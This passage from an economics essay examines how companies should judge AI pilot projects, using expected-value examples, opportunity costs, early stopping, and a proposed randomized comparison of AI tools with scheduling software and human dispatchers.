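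The J-curve is easy to misuse, because a project that will never work looks the same in its first year as one that will. If the repair firm's system turned out to be useless, two employees would still have spent a year on it, and productivity would have fallen by 20%. The owner cannot tell from the losses alone whether to wait. She would learn more by trying the system on a few jobs each month and checking whether those jobs take less time.

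The results from Yu and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Companies at level 5 may have become more profitable after a costly pilot, or they may be the few whose pilots worked, while the rest stayed at level 3 or gave up. Either explanation would produce low average profits at the pilot stage and high ones at level 5, but only the first would give a struggling company much reason to be patient.

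### When a pilot will probably fail

Even if most AI projects fail for good, starting them can be sensible. Suppose a delivery company can run an AI pilot for $200,000, with a 10% chance of a gain worth $3 million and a 90% chance of nothing. The average result is:

0.10 × $3,000,000 − $200,000 = $100,000

The pilot is worth running, although it will probably fail. A company that ran many like it would make money even if about 90% of them failed. It would need to be large enough to absorb the losses, because even ten independent pilots, costing $2 million in total, have a 35% chance of all failing.

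Now suppose the company could instead install scheduling software with a net value of $400,000, but has only enough staff for one project. The pilot still makes money on average, but $300,000 less than the software would. To match the software, the pilot would need a 20% chance of success. An executive who asks only whether the pilot has a positive expected return will approve it and miss the loss.

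If the company can do both projects and they solve different problems, it should do both. But if both are meant to improve the same delivery routes, their gains can't simply be added together, because once the software has improved the routes, the AI tool's gain is only the further improvement it makes.

The choice also depends heavily on the chance of success, so the denominator in the NANDA chart matters. At a 5% chance, the pilot loses $50,000 on average. At 25%, it earns an average of $550,000, more than the software. The company can't learn its own chances from either figure, because they depend on the tool and the problem, but a manager would choose the software if guided by the 5% figure and the pilot if guided by the 25% figure.

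A company can improve its average result by stopping failing pilots early. Suppose the first $40,000 of the pilot's budget is enough to show whether the tool will work. The company then spends the other $160,000 only in the one case in ten where it does. The average cost falls to $56,000 and the average result rises to $244,000, though the company still abandons 90% of such pilots. A high abandonment rate may therefore reflect careful testing, and it is weak evidence of waste unless one also knows how much the company spent before stopping. In this example, the scheduling software would still be the better choice.

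### Compared with what?

None of these surveys compares AI projects with the older methods they replaced. Yotzov et al. and Baslandze et al. asked executives what difference AI had made. Yu et al. compared companies that used AI with companies, or earlier years, that showed no sign of it. The managers in Gartner's survey judged projects against their expectations, and the NANDA researchers relied on remarks about results.

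An AI tool can therefore count as a success in all of these estimates and still be the wrong purchase. If the repair firm replaces the dispatcher's 60-minute plan with a 55-minute AI plan, productivity rises and the owner may report a gain, but a solver would have found a 47-minute plan. Conversely, an AI tool that matched the solver at a lower cost might count as a failure if the vendor had promised a 40-minute plan.

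There is better evidence for single tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared support agents who had an AI tool with agents still using the company's existing systems, but did not test other ways of spending the same money, such as better training or a better search tool. Albrecht and colleagues compared programs written by an AI agent with commercial solvers. They measured the length of the schedules but did not estimate what a better schedule would be worth to a factory.

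A company with many branches could make the missing comparison itself. A repair chain with 30 depots could randomly assign ten to use an AI rostering tool, ten to use scheduling software, and ten to keep having dispatchers plan the work as before. After a year it could compare driving time, missed appointments and the full cost of each method, including the hours staff spent correcting mistakes. If the AI depots did better than the dispatchers but no better than the depots with scheduling software, the chain would know that the AI had paid off, but that it should have bought the scheduling software instead.
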